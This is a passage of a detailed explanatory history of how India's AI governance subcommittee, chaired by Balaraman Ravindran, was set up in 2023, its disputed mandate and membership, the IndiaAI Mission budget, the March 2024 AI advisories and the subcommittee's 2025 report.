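# How India's AI Governance Subcommittee Was Set Up

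## Who made AI policy in India before the subcommittee existed

The Subcommittee on AI Governance and Guidelines Development advised the Indian government on how to govern artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set it up on 9 November 2023, with Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras as chairman, according to CeRAI's *Advisory Activities*, a page of Ravindran's own Centre for Responsible AI. It worked under a larger Advisory Group chaired by the government's Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA). IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, describes the subcommittee's job as providing "actionable recommendations".

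By the time the subcommittee was set up, several Indian government bodies had been writing about AI for more than five years, and they did not all have the same aims.

### Three bodies and their powers

MeitY is the body that writes rules. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, calls it the "nodal ministry" for technology regulation, meaning the ministry that leads on it. MeitY administers the Information Technology Act, 2000. Rules under that Act, such as those on social media platforms and other online intermediaries, bind companies because Parliament gave the government the power to make them.

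The PSA's office advises the Prime Minister and the cabinet on science and technology, according to WE Worldwide's *Advancing AI Adoption for Citizen Centric Governance* (2024). It can bring ministries together, but it cannot issue regulations and has no industry to supervise. Ajay Kumar Sood was the PSA in 2023.

NITI Aayog is the government's policy think tank. It writes strategies and papers, some of them very influential, and leaves it to ministries to act on them.

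An Indian ministry can create a committee by executive order, without going to Parliament. The order names the members and sets their terms of reference, a written list of tasks. Such a committee can study a question, hear from people, draft text and make recommendations. It can't fine a company, license a product or instruct another ministry, and the ministry that created it may shelve its report. Mohanty and Sahu use "binding regulation" only for a law or other framework that makes obligations legally enforceable. A committee's recommendation becomes binding in this sense only if Parliament passes an Act, a ministry issues rules under an existing Act, or a regulator uses the powers in its own statute. The subcommittee was an advisory body of this kind, and so, in effect, were most of the bodies whose work came before it.

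### NITI Aayog goes first, and MeitY objects

In the 2018–19 budget speech, the finance minister gave NITI Aayog the task of establishing a national AI programme, according to the OECD's entry on India's *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*. On 8 February 2018 the Committee of Secretaries, which brings together the ministries' top civil servants, asked NITI Aayog to write a national strategy in consultation with ministries, academics and the private sector. NITI Aayog published a discussion paper on 4 June that focused on five sectors: healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport. MeitY was also drafting AI policy that year. SCC Online's *Finalisation of National Artificial Intelligence Mission* (2018) reports that it had set up four AI committees of its own to create a policy framework.

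NITI Aayog's discussion paper, *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, did not settle who would do what. Amitabh Kant, then NITI Aayog's chief executive, wrote in the foreword that it deliberately avoided specifics such as execution and cost because those first needed wider consultation and consensus.

NITI Aayog and MeitY then fell out over execution and cost. In September 2019, Roychoudhury and Alawadhi blamed the delay of a planned national AI centre on a "long-standing tiff" over which of them would lead the project, in *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal*. The finance ministry's expenditure committee had cleared ₹7,000 crore for NITI Aayog (70 billion rupees, or just under a billion dollars at the time). MeitY had sent the same committee a separate proposal for ₹400 crore (4 billion rupees).

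The government responded by forming a committee under the then PSA, K. VijayRaghavan, with the chief executive of NITI Aayog and the secretaries of MeitY and the Department of Science and Technology as its other members. According to an unnamed official cited in Hunt (2019), *Indian government intervenes in battle over AI roles*, its task was to eliminate duplicated work and specify which agency would implement what. A senior NITI Aayog official told the same newspaper that there was no tension. The following year, MeitY got the larger role and would implement the programme, while NITI Aayog would help with planning, according to government sources cited in Communications Today's *MeitY to implement AI mission, while Niti Aayog will help in planning*.

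NITI Aayog published two more papers in 2021. The first, in February, set out seven principles for responsible AI, which Access Partnership's *The Key Policy Frameworks Governing AI in India* lists as safety and reliability, inclusivity and non-discrimination, equality, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and the protection of positive human values. The second, in August, covered how to put the principles into practice through regulation, training and incentives for companies to design with ethics in mind. Neither paper was binding, and they gave little detail on what might go wrong. Mohanty and Sahu complain that a NITI Aayog report from that year refers to "risks and considerations" without spelling out the risks. Still, the papers were the closest thing India had to an official statement on AI ethics, and ministers continued to cite them.

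### Three positions in five months

On 9 March 2023, in Bengaluru, MeitY presented its plan for a Digital India Act to replace the Information Technology Act. The slides, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), cover topics ranging from app stores to spy-camera glasses. One bullet point among dozens proposes the "definition and regulation" of high-risk AI systems, through a legal and institutional framework for testing their quality. It also covers algorithmic accountability, checks for security vulnerabilities, and the use of AI in ad-targeting and content moderation. Another slide calls for a "whole-of-government response", with a dedicated inquiry agency and a specialised framework for settling disputes. There was no bill yet, and the last slide lists "Draft Bill" as a step to follow a comparative study of other countries' laws.

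Less than four weeks later, the government seemed to tell Parliament the opposite. In a written reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house, on 5 April, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that the government "is not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth* (2023). Vaishnaw also acknowledged ethical concerns and risks around AI, and pointed to NITI Aayog's responsible-AI papers.

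MeitY then clarified in May 2023 that it would regulate high-risk AI to the extent needed to protect users from harm, possibly in a chapter of the Digital India Act, though it might not pass a separate AI law yet, according to a lawyer's overview from Chambers. In August, Udayavani's commentary *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023) called this a U-turn.

The two positions overlapped, since the plan to regulate high-risk systems was already on MeitY's slides in March, before the April reply to Parliament. They were compatible on paper, because the government could include a few provisions on dangerous uses in a general internet law without passing a law devoted to AI. It is unclear whether anyone in government had reconciled them at the time, and a company trying to plan around the April reply would have had good reason to feel misled by May. In November 2024,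 Mohanty and Sahu still described the Act as a proposal and reported that MeitY was considering amendments to the old Act because they would take less time.

The boldest proposal came from the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). In June 2019 the Department of Telecommunications asked TRAI how AI and big data could improve the quality and security of phone networks. TRAI published a consultation paper in August 2022, received comments from 22 stakeholders, and concluded that it could not sensibly treat telecoms in isolation. Its *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023), dated 20 July, urged the government to adopt a regulatory framework for AI in every sector, with legally binding obligations for high-risk uses that directly affect people.

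The centre of TRAI's proposal was an independent statutory authority, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India, which it said the government should establish "immediately". The authority would frame regulations and decide which principles of responsible AI apply to which uses. In TRAI's example, a system dealing with public health would have to meet all five principles in its table, while a chatbot would have to meet only the one on transparency and explainability. TRAI also wanted a purely advisory "multi stakeholder body" with seats for six ministries and departments, four people from industry, two academics, a lawyer, a cybersecurity expert and up to two others.

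TRAI's design includes both an advisory part and a part that makes regulations. The subcommittee MeitY created that November resembled the advisory part in its composition and powers. The regulation-making part would have needed legislation.

TRAI also had an interest in the outcome. It argued that too many statutory bodies cause confusion, so the new authority's work should go to TRAI itself, with suitable changes to the TRAI Act. The press release that TRAI (2023) issued the same day leaves out this recommendation. Although TRAI wanted to be the AI regulator, it recommended making MeitY the administrative ministry for AI, to help coordination among central ministries, states and local bodies. These recommendations did not bind the government, even though they came from a statutory regulator.

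### The IndiaAI expert groups

MeitY's own large project in 2023 was about building AI. It had set up seven working groups of academics, company executives and officials to design a programme called IndiaAI, and they submitted their report on 13 October. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for IT, called the report a "guiding roadmap" for the country's AI ecosystem (Singal, 2023, *First Edition of IndiaAI report submitted to Centre*).

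The subjects of the seven groups, as the IndiaAI expert group report sets them out, were:

- three centres of excellence for AI research at leading academic institutions;
- a national platform for sharing datasets;
- the design of a National Data Management Office;
- funding for AI start-ups;
- AI skills and curricula;
- computing capacity;
- AI chips.

No group focused on AI regulation. The report's introduction instead lists "Responsible AI" as one of four components of the National Program on AI, an older MeitY scheme that IndiaAI was meant to complement.

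Governance comes up only briefly. The group on the data office proposed a non-statutory agency that would "work like a regulator" in several respects, but it would oversee how government departments collect, store and share data. The computing group mentioned a need for regulatory guidelines on data privacy, AI ethics and interoperability, and for vetting AI developers to prevent leaks and misuse, but only in one item of a list that was mostly about computing capacity and pricing models. Neither group worked out who should answer for harm that an AI system causes or which existing laws already cover it, so MeitY's most detailed AI document had barely addressed these questions less than a month before the ministry created the subcommittee.

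Ravindran is the one personal link between the two exercises. He sat on the first working group, on centres of excellence, which P. J. Narayanan of IIIT Hyderabad chaired. The group dealt with research institutions, and its other members included people from Microsoft, Intel and the software industry association NASSCOM.

The name "IndiaAI" on this report, or on any other document from 2023, is not evidence that the IndiaAI Mission already existed. The name is now best known from the Mission, a spending programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024, but MeitY had been using it for years. According to EnsureIAS's *The First Edition of the IndiaAI Report* (2023), MeitY launched a website called IndiaAI in 2020 with its e-governance division and NASSCOM. TRAI's recommendations call the same site the National AI Portal. Access Partnership notes that in March 2023 MeitY also introduced a programme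 called IndiaAI, with a task force to draw up its roadmap. Access Partnership treats this programme as the National Program on AI under another name, while the expert groups' report treats them as separate.

### Divisions in government, and why the PSA did the consulting

The best account of what officials thought of this is the Carnegie India paper. Mohanty and Sahu interviewed seventeen people for it: senior government officials, industry executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars who work on AI policy in India. They also drew on several months of public and private discussions. All seventeen are anonymous, and the paper does not give the number in each group, so a reader can't tell how many officials support a remark about the government. The paper is good evidence that the divisions existed, but weaker evidence of how they stood in the autumn of 2023, because it came out in November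 2024, a year after the subcommittee was created.

Mohanty and Sahu found that the government had "oscillated" since 2022 between leaving AI alone and intervening directly, because people inside it disagreed. MeitY favoured a light touch, while a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had published a report calling for "proactive regulatory intervention". One official who played a key part in framing AI policy told them that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks. Another official suggested that a March 2024 advisory, which told companies to get permission before deploying certain AI models, resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's idea. This claim rests on one unnamed person and is convenient for MeitY, because the advisory was badly received.

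Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement across government, industry and civil society that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for now. People disagreed about how new the risks were, how far existing law could deal with them, and which binding rules India should introduce and when.

The government gave the PSA's office the task of consulting the ministries and providing "strategic guidance" on AI regulation. Mohanty and Sahu record this without giving a reason, but the history suggests one. AI affects health, finance, telecoms and many other fields, and MeitY has no authority over the ministries and regulators in charge of them. MeitY was also a party to the argument and had a known preference. The PSA's office advises the whole cabinet, had no regulatory powers at stake, and had already mediated between MeitY and NITI Aayog in 2019.

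Mohanty and Sahu would have given the job of coordinating AI policy to the Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat rather than the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA), citing the two bodies' "cross-agency mandate and strong leadership". The PSA can convene ministries and present a common view to the cabinet, but a ministry that dislikes the result can ignore it.

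## How the subcommittee was created in November 2023, and its mandate

The government set up the Advisory Group in 2023 to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework", and the subcommittee followed on 9 November that year. The official accounts give no exact date for the Advisory Group. Annexure 1 of the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which MeitY released in November 2025, gives only the year. Independent Directors Databank (2025), a register of Indian company directors, gives "late 2023".

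A brief by USISPF, a US-India business forum, gives 9 November as the date for the Advisory Group instead. This is probably a mistake, since Ravindran's centre and most later accounts give that date for the subcommittee. The brief's next sentence also names Ravindran as head of "the Subcommittee" without having mentioned one before, as if a line had been lost in editing. The brief puts the IndiaAI Mission's budget at almost $12 million, about a hundredth of the $1.3 billion that Mohanty and Sahu give.

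### Who created the subcommittee

The accounts differ on which body was responsible:

- MeitY constituted it, according to CeRAI, the Centre for Internet & Society (an Indian research organisation), the legal news site Mondaq's *Report on AI Governance Guidelines*, and a Hindustan Times story reposted as SFIT Library's *Government panel suggests AI incident* (2025).
- The PSA's committee set it up "after extensive deliberations", according to Annexure 1 of the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The law firm note Fox Mandal's *Harm Mitigation as the Core Regulatory Principle for AI Governance* also credits the Advisory Group.
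- MeitY convened it and it reported to the PSA, according to Mohanty and Sahu.

IndiaAI avoids the question. Its page has the subcommittee "formed" under the Advisory Group's guidance, and doesn't name the body that formed it.

The four sources in the first group are weaker evidence than four independent sources would be. CeRAI and the Centre for Internet & Society describe the subcommittee's creation and task in almost identical words, so either one copied the other or both copied a third text. CeRAI's page is still strong evidence, because Ravindran runs the centre and presumably received the order appointing him. The same entry lists his chairmanship under the PSA's office and names MeitY as the body that created the subcommittee, so his centre evidently saw no contradiction between the two.

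Annexure 1 also comes from people in a position to know. Ravindran chaired the committee that wrote the Guidelines, Sood wrote the preface, and S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, wrote the foreword. But they were writing two years later, and the annexure doesn't say when the subcommittee was created. Its creation is attributed to "the committee under PSA" in one paragraph and to the PSA himself in the next. Fox Mandal's note adds little, since it also dates the subcommittee's report to January 2024, a year too early.

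The accounts fit together if the PSA's Advisory Group "set up" the subcommittee by deciding that it should exist, MeitY then formally "constituted" it by issuing the order, and the subcommittee reported back to the PSA. Mohanty and Sahu describe both MeitY's role and the PSA's. Mohanty later served on the drafting committee, whose report credits the PSA's side. He may not have written the annexure, but the two descriptions were close enough for him to put his name to both.

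MeitY can set up a body with members from outside the ministry, as a later order shows. MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), dated 13 April 2026, created a group that includes the PSA, the government's Chief Economic Adviser and the chief executive of NITI Aayog, none of whom works for MeitY. The order is an office memorandum, the standard form for administrative decisions in Indian ministries. A deputy secretary signed it and the IT minister approved it.

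Alternatively, the PSA's office may have issued the 2023 order itself, and people may have later credited MeitY because MeitY published the subcommittee's report. The PSA's office does create committees. According to CeRAI, Sood's predecessor, K. VijayRaghavan, started a task force on cybersecurity for AI, which Ravindran chaired. But this explanation is the less likely of the two, because it requires Ravindran's own centre to be wrong about who appointed him.

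MeitY's statements to Parliament make it less clear who created the parent body. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) reproduces a reply in which MeitY says it also constituted that body, a "multi-stakeholder advisory committee" under the PSA. The reply also mentions "the report" that was out for public consultation, which was the subcommittee's, so its drafter may have confused the two bodies. Independent Directors Databank says the PSA formed the Advisory Group. Other MeitY replies to Parliament say "the Government" formed it, which could mean either MeitY or the PSA.

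The founding order of 9 November 2023 does not appear to be public. If it resembles the 2026 order, it names the issuing office, the person who approved it, the members and the original terms of reference. A search for it could start with the file behind the 2026 order. MeitY seems to have opened that file in 2023, based on its number, ET/9/2023-ET, but the file may not contain the subcommittee's papers.

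### Reporting line and members

Ravindran sat on both the subcommittee and the Advisory Group it reported to, so he could explain the subcommittee's work to the group. The recommendations went to the Advisory Group, which represented several ministries, although MeitY eventually published them.

It is unclear whether the Advisory Group had to approve the subcommittee's report. The background section reproduced in Lexplosion's *MeitY invites public comments on AI governance guidelines* calls the recommendations the subcommittee's "independent perspective". This wording would let the PSA and MeitY publish the report without committing themselves to it.

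Sources describe the Advisory Group's membership fairly consistently. MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a written reply to the Lok Sabha on 31 July 2024, mentions government officials, industry leaders and academics. Business Standard's *AI Framework on Anvil, Brainstorming Begins* (2024) reported in April that the PSA's committee included several ministries, academics, NASSCOM and the Indian Software Product Industry Round Table (iSPIRT), a technology think tank.

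None of these descriptions mentions consumer groups, trade unions or rights organisations. In their July question, the MPs had asked specifically about engagement with civil society, but the reply named no civil society organisation. Some of the civil society figures Mohanty and Sahu consulted wanted women, gig workers and marginalised groups to have more of a voice in the debate, and expected these groups to suffer most from badly used AI.

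Besides Ravindran, Annexure 1 names two members of the subcommittee, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma. Ghosh was president of NASSCOM in November 2023, but the Guidelines list her as a Distinguished Fellow of NITI Aayog, the post she held by 2025. Sharma was a co-founder of iSPIRT.

Ghosh headed the software industry's main lobby group when the subcommittee began work, though a reader who sees only her 2025 title would take her for a government adviser. Counting her, two of the three known members came from organisations close to the technology industry, but the balance of the whole subcommittee could have been quite different.

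According to the annexure, the subcommittee "included" these three, so there were probably other members, some of whom may have been officials. No full list appears to be public. In *Govt panel for an inter-ministerial body to oversee AI regulation*, Mishra described a committee that had members from several central ministries and had submitted a report in 2024, but did not name it. It could be the Advisory Group or the subcommittee.

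Ravindran belonged to the Advisory Group, and NASSCOM and iSPIRT both had seats on it by April 2024. The subcommittee seems to have been a smaller working party drawn largely from the Advisory Group, as one would expect if the group had decided to create it. This gives some support to the account in Annexure 1.

Other committees are easy to confuse with these two. Ravindran also sits on a MeitY committee on deepfakes, which exists because a court ordered the government to appoint its members. CeRAI dates the order to 21 November without giving a year. The year is almost certainly 2024 rather than 2023, because MeitY left this committee out of its July 2024 reply and mentioned it in another reply that December. The PSA also chairs a second multi-stakeholder committee on AI, which dates from 2 June 2025, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. Its job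 is to map different ministries' AI projects and prevent duplication, and its terms of reference do not mention regulation.

### Three versions of the mandate

CeRAI and the Centre for Internet & Society's comments give the shortest version of the subcommittee's task, which was to "analyse gaps" and offer recommendations for a comprehensive framework for governing AI. A gap analysis here means checking which harms from AI are already covered by existing law, such as the Information Technology Act and the Copyright Act, and which are not. This version is probably the closest available to the original, because these accounts link it directly to the order of 9 November. However, they were all written later, and the order itself may have listed more.

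The second version of the mandate is the Advisory Group's. In a July 2024 reply to the Lok Sabha, MeitY said the group was to promote innovation and provide guardrails to protect ordinary citizens from misuse and harm. Its terms of reference also included writing ethical guidelines adapted to India that would encourage "trustworthy, fair, and inclusive AI". MeitY listed this as one item among others, so Parliament did not get the full list. The subcommittee would have inherited these aims in a general way, but the reply does not specifically assign it the ethical guidelines.

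The third version came out in November 2025, in Annexure 1 of the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. It is the most detailed of the three and has five terms:

- recommend a governance framework that encourages the use of AI and limits its risks to individuals and society;
- explain why India's approach suits local conditions;
- build trust, so that AI contributes to long-term growth and to a resilient digital economy;
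- give companies practical guidelines that make it easier to do business and help Indian firms compete abroad;
- give regulators and sectoral agencies principles for decisions about AI in their own fields.

MeitY published this list two years after the subcommittee was created, and the annexure presents it as the joint terms of reference of the subcommittee and the drafting committee. The drafting committee did not exist until July 2025, so the list is unlikely to have been the original text for both and can't be assumed to be the subcommittee's 2023 instructions.

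The Guidelines give two different accounts of the drafting committee's mandate. Their executive summary describes it as drawing on available literature, reviewing existing laws, studying developments abroad and developing suitable guidelines. The annexure's five terms leave out the review of existing laws, although this was the core of the subcommittee's task in the earliest version. They add business competitiveness, which neither of the other two versions mentions. The second term also requires a rationale for "India's approach", which makes more sense if the government had already settled on one. This suggests that someone wrote or rewrote the list in 2025 to match the document it accompanied, though the 2023 order could prove this wrong.

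### From "regulatory framework" to "guidelines"

The Advisory Group's title referred to a regulatory framework, which could have meant binding rules. The subcommittee's title, "AI Governance and Guidelines Development", suggested a softer approach. Guidelines are not binding on their own, and governance can include voluntary commitments, technical standards and coordination between ministries as well as laws.

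MeitY used "regulatory" for the Advisory Group and "governance" for its subcommittee during the same period, so the difference in wording is not clear evidence of a retreat from regulation over two years. In MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), a reply to the upper house of Parliament on 6 December, the Advisory Group still has "regulatory" in its title, while its objective is to develop a "Responsible AI framework". The same pairing appears in MeitY's *Safeguarding Privacy and Addressing Bias in AI Applications* (2025), from March of that year. By then MeitY had already published the subcommittee's report with "Governance Guidelines" in its title.

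People outside the subcommittee may not have noticed the distinction, since Mohanty and Sahu described its unpublished draft in November 2024 as a report on "AI Regulation". Either the draft had a different title then or this was just what people called it. The subcommittee's current name comes from documents published in 2025 or later, and only the founding order could show whether it had that name from the start.

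The Guidelines drop the word "regulatory" from their account of the Advisory Group. Annexure 1 omits the group's title and describes its purpose as examining "various issues relating to AI". This is much vaguer than developing a regulatory framework, and it fits the Guidelines' conclusion that India does not need a separate AI law for now.

### Why November 2023

No available source gives a reason for the date, but the Indian government took other steps on AI around the same time. On 1 and 2 November, the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where India joined other countries in signing a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The following week, when the subcommittee was created, MeitY sent social media companies an advisory on deepfakes after a faked video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna spread online. The advisory reminded them of their existing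 duties to remove such material.

Either event could have added some urgency, but there is reason to doubt that either caused the decision. The Advisory Group already existed, and if Annexure 1 is right about its "extensive deliberations", the idea of a subcommittee was probably under discussion before Bletchley. None of the three versions of the mandate mentions deepfakes, which MeitY handled through advisories to platforms and later through the separate committee.

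India's diplomatic calendar is another possible explanation. In December 2023, the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, noted that the G20 had agreed under India's presidency to pursue a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" to AI (ORF 2023). The phrase includes both "regulatory" and "governance", and the titles of the Advisory Group and the subcommittee differ in the same choice of words. The United Nations had set up its own AI advisory body in October, and India was about to host the December summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental forum.

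According to Chambers' *India's Initiatives on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, MeitY reportedly hoped in mid-December for a global agreement on AI regulation within six to nine months. If the government expected to negotiate such an agreement, it had good reason to work out its own position first. This is a guess about motive, however, and the work took far longer than nine months.

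## The IndiaAI Mission's approval and the year of drafting, 2024

The Union Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024, 119 days after the subcommittee was set up, so the Mission did not create it. People confuse the two because MeitY was involved in both and because one small part of the Mission deals with AI governance.

### Seven pillars and ₹10,371.92 crore

The Mission is a five-year spending programme with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore, or about 104 billion rupees. A unit of the Digital India Corporation, a company under MeitY, runs it, according to the government's announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. The Mission has seven components, which MeitY calls pillars. In a reply to the upper house of Parliament on 20 December 2024, MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), the ministry gave the allocation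 for each:

| Pillar | What it pays for | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 10,000 or more graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian-built AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | funding for AI start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | university courses, fellowships and training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
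| Application Development | AI tools for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | a single source of non-personal data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | responsible-AI tools, checklists, guidelines and governance frameworks | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

Safe and Trusted AI received ₹20.46 crore, about 0.2% of the total. Over five years, that is about ₹4 crore a year, or roughly half a million dollars. Overheads received five times as much, and the computing pillar received 223 times as much.

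This is weak evidence that the government didn't care about governance, because GPUs are expensive, while a committee of professors and officials can write guidelines for very little money. But ₹4 crore a year would not pay for much testing of AI systems, or for many specialists to do it. The figures are also allocations, not spending. The MP asked in December how much of the money had been used, and MeitY did not say in its reply.

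### In what sense the subcommittee was "under" the Mission

The Cabinet included "guidelines and governance frameworks" in the remit of the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. The subcommittee had been working on the same subject since November, and from March 2024 that subject was part of the Mission and had a budget line. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* of 2025 also tie AI governance to this pillar. In this sense, the subcommittee's work came under the IndiaAI Mission.

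The phrase is misleading if it means that the Mission created or ran the subcommittee. The subcommittee predates the Mission and reported to the PSA, not to the unit that runs the Mission. It is unclear who paid the subcommittee's costs, if it had any significant ones, and no available source says that the Mission did.

MeitY itself treated the subcommittee as separate from the Safe and Trusted AI pillar in 2024. Its December list of the pillar's achievements consists of eight research projects, including IIT Jodhpur's work on "machine unlearning" (making a trained model forget particular data) and Civic Data Labs' toolkit for auditing algorithms, which was still being built. The subcommittee isn't on the list, although it had a draft report by then.

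IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw answered another question on the same day, in MeitY's *Leveraging AI to Improve Governance and Public Services* (2024). He traced the Mission to the seven expert groups that had reported in October 2023. He mentioned the PSA's Advisory Group only at the end, in a passage on safeguards that also covered the rules for online intermediaries and the data protection law. The MP had asked about projects and misuse in separate parts, which partly explains this placement, but Vaishnaw could still have presented the Advisory Group as part of the Mission's governance work.

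None of the expert groups had worked on regulation, so the Safe and Trusted AI pillar may have come from the "Responsible AI" component of MeitY's older National Program on AI instead. The subcommittee's existence may also have encouraged MeitY to include a governance pillar, which would reverse the usual account, but the Cabinet's announcement doesn't mention the subcommittee.

The USISPF brief (2025), for example, reverses the order of events. It describes the Mission's budget, argues that such an outlay "requires support at the policy and regulatory level", and says that the government, "recognising this", formed the Advisory Group on 9 November 2023. But the Cabinet approved the budget four months after the date it gives for the group's formation.

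The Mission's planning may still have been part of the background to the subcommittee. MeitY received the expert groups' report on 13 October 2023, 27 days before the date of the subcommittee, and wanted to spend heavily on AI. It may have wanted advice on governance to be ready when the money arrived, though no official account gives this as a reason for setting up the subcommittee.

### The March advisories

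On 1 March 2024, six days before the Cabinet's decision, MeitY sent internet platforms an advisory that alarmed the technology industry. In *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), the ministry told them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to users in India. They also had to label such models as fallible, make sure AI on their services did not threaten the electoral process, and put permanent identifiers on synthetic material that could be used as misinformation. MeitY wanted the platforms to comply "with immediate effect" and report back within 15 days.

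The timing suggests that the request was partly a reaction to Google's Gemini. A week earlier, on 23 February, a minister had publicly attacked the tool over one of its responses, according to Cyprus Mail's *India asks tech firms to seek approval before releasing unreliable AI tools* (2024). A general election was also due that spring.

The advisory's legal force was doubtful. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law. MeitY warned of prosecution for breaches of the Information Technology Act and its rules, but it cited no provision in either requiring companies to get permission for an AI model. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, complained that MeitY had not made clear which platforms it meant, what counted as unreliable, or what would happen to a company that ignored the advisory.

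Start-ups warned that the permission requirement could put them out of business and favour large firms, which can afford to comply. The following Monday, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for IT, wrote on X that it applied only to large platforms and not to start-ups, as Asia Financial reported. The advisory has no exemption for start-ups and addresses "all intermediaries or platforms".

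MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, a day before the companies' reports were due. The new version dropped the permission requirement, "presumably due to industry concerns", according to *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), a note by the law firm AZB & Partners. The new advisory kept the parts on deepfakes and was still in force that November.

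An official told Mohanty and Sahu that another agency was behind the first advisory, but they do not name the agency. The advisory itself offers some evidence against the claim. It came from MeitY's own Cyber Law and Data Governance Group, is worded as a continuation of an advisory of 26 December 2023, and has the next number on the same file. Most of it therefore looks like part of the ministry's existing work on deepfakes and misinformation. However, the permission clause departs from MeitY's usual light-touch approach, and another agency could have asked for that clause alone.

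No available source connects the subcommittee with either advisory. MeitY did not mention the subcommittee or the Advisory Group in the first advisory, and neither did Nachiappan in an analysis of the episode. Mohanty and Sahu discuss both the advisories and the subcommittee within a few paragraphs, without suggesting that one influenced the other. The advisories interpreted duties that platforms already had under the IT rules, while the subcommittee was reviewing the law as a whole.

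### How the public learned of the work

The earliest press report that probably concerns the subcommittee appeared on 31 March 2024. The committee, which Mishra described without naming, had submitted its report "last month", which would be February. It wanted an inter-ministerial body to oversee AI regulation, a role for every ministry, and a disclosure rule for companies whose AI harms a user.

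These proposals resemble the subcommittee's report, which also called for coordination between ministries and the reporting of AI incidents. But the committee's members came from several central ministries, which fits the Advisory Group better. If the proposals did come from the subcommittee, the government already had advice to share the work among ministries when MeitY issued the March advisory, though it would still be unknown whether the people who wrote the advisory had seen that advice.

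But less than three weeks later, on 19 April, Mishra reported in *Artificial intelligence framework on the anvil, brainstorming begins* that the PSA's committee was still developing a framework. Both stories could be right if the subcommittee handed over a first draft in February and the Advisory Group then began to discuss it. The stories could also be about two different committees.

According to the April story, the government was expected to introduce a dedicated regulation or comprehensive framework after the Lok Sabha elections. Rediff (2024), which carried the same text ten days later, highlighted a line about "legislation" to reduce harm to users and make platforms more accountable. The elections ended in June, and no AI law followed that year. Either the journalist's sources expected something stronger than what the subcommittee was drafting, or the plan changed.

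On 31 July, Jitin Prasada, who had succeeded Chandrasekhar as minister of state, answered a question in Parliament from two MPs about the Advisory Group. Inc42's *Advisory Group Constituted To Build AI Regulatory Framework* reported the group's creation as news, although it had existed since the previous year. The article, which quotes Prasada's answer, doesn't mention a subcommittee or a draft.

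Hindustan Times reported on the draft's contents in October, according to its own later story, which SFIT Library reposted. On 21 November, Mohanty and Sahu wrote that a subcommittee had prepared a draft report that the government had not yet published. They were the first of these sources to identify the subcommittee as a separate body, more than a year after its creation, unless Hindustan Times had done so in October.

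MeitY did not mention the draft in its answers to Parliament on 20 December, although the report was only weeks from publication.

This silence meant that outsiders could not build on the subcommittee's analysis or point out its mistakes. In November, Mohanty and Sahu recommended that the government comprehensively analyze gaps in existing law, the task the subcommittee had been given a year earlier. It is unclear whether they thought the subcommittee's draft was inadequate or had not read it. One of the legal experts they interviewed suggested that policymakers spend the next six to twelve months applying existing laws to AI, with the Department of Legal Affairs in charge.

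In December 2024, while the subcommittee was still drafting its report, the Reserve Bank of India announced its own committee to develop a framework for the ethical use of AI in finance, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology.

### Possible reasons for the delay

In the available sources, no official publicly explains why the draft took so long to appear. Mohanty and Sahu come closest to an explanation when they write that the government was "still building consensus while adopting a cautious approach", but they are describing AI policy in general and do not say that a particular ministry delayed the report. Still, the explanation fits the divisions they found in government, and consulting the ministries was the PSA's job.

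The election could also explain why nothing came out between March and June, when the government was campaigning and then appointing new ministers, but it can't explain the following six months. MeitY was still weighing its legal options that autumn, including amendments to the Information Technology Act. It may have been reluctant to publish recommendations before it knew which of them it could accept.

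The length of the delay is uncertain. If Mishra was describing the subcommittee's report, the government held some version of it for about eleven months before publishing it in January 2025. If the subcommittee finished its draft shortly before Hindustan Times obtained the contents in October, the wait was closer to three months, which is unremarkable for a document that several ministries had to read.

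## From the subcommittee's report to MeitY's guidelines, 2025 and 2026

MeitY published the subcommittee's report on 6 January 2025, almost fourteen months after the subcommittee was set up, and gave the public three weeks to comment.

### A coordinating committee with its staff in MeitY

The subcommittee made six recommendations, according to Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025):

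- a permanent Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee to bring together the authorities that deal with AI;
- a Technical Secretariat inside MeitY to advise the committee and study India's AI ecosystem as a whole;
- a database of AI incidents, meaning problems that AI systems have caused in the real world;
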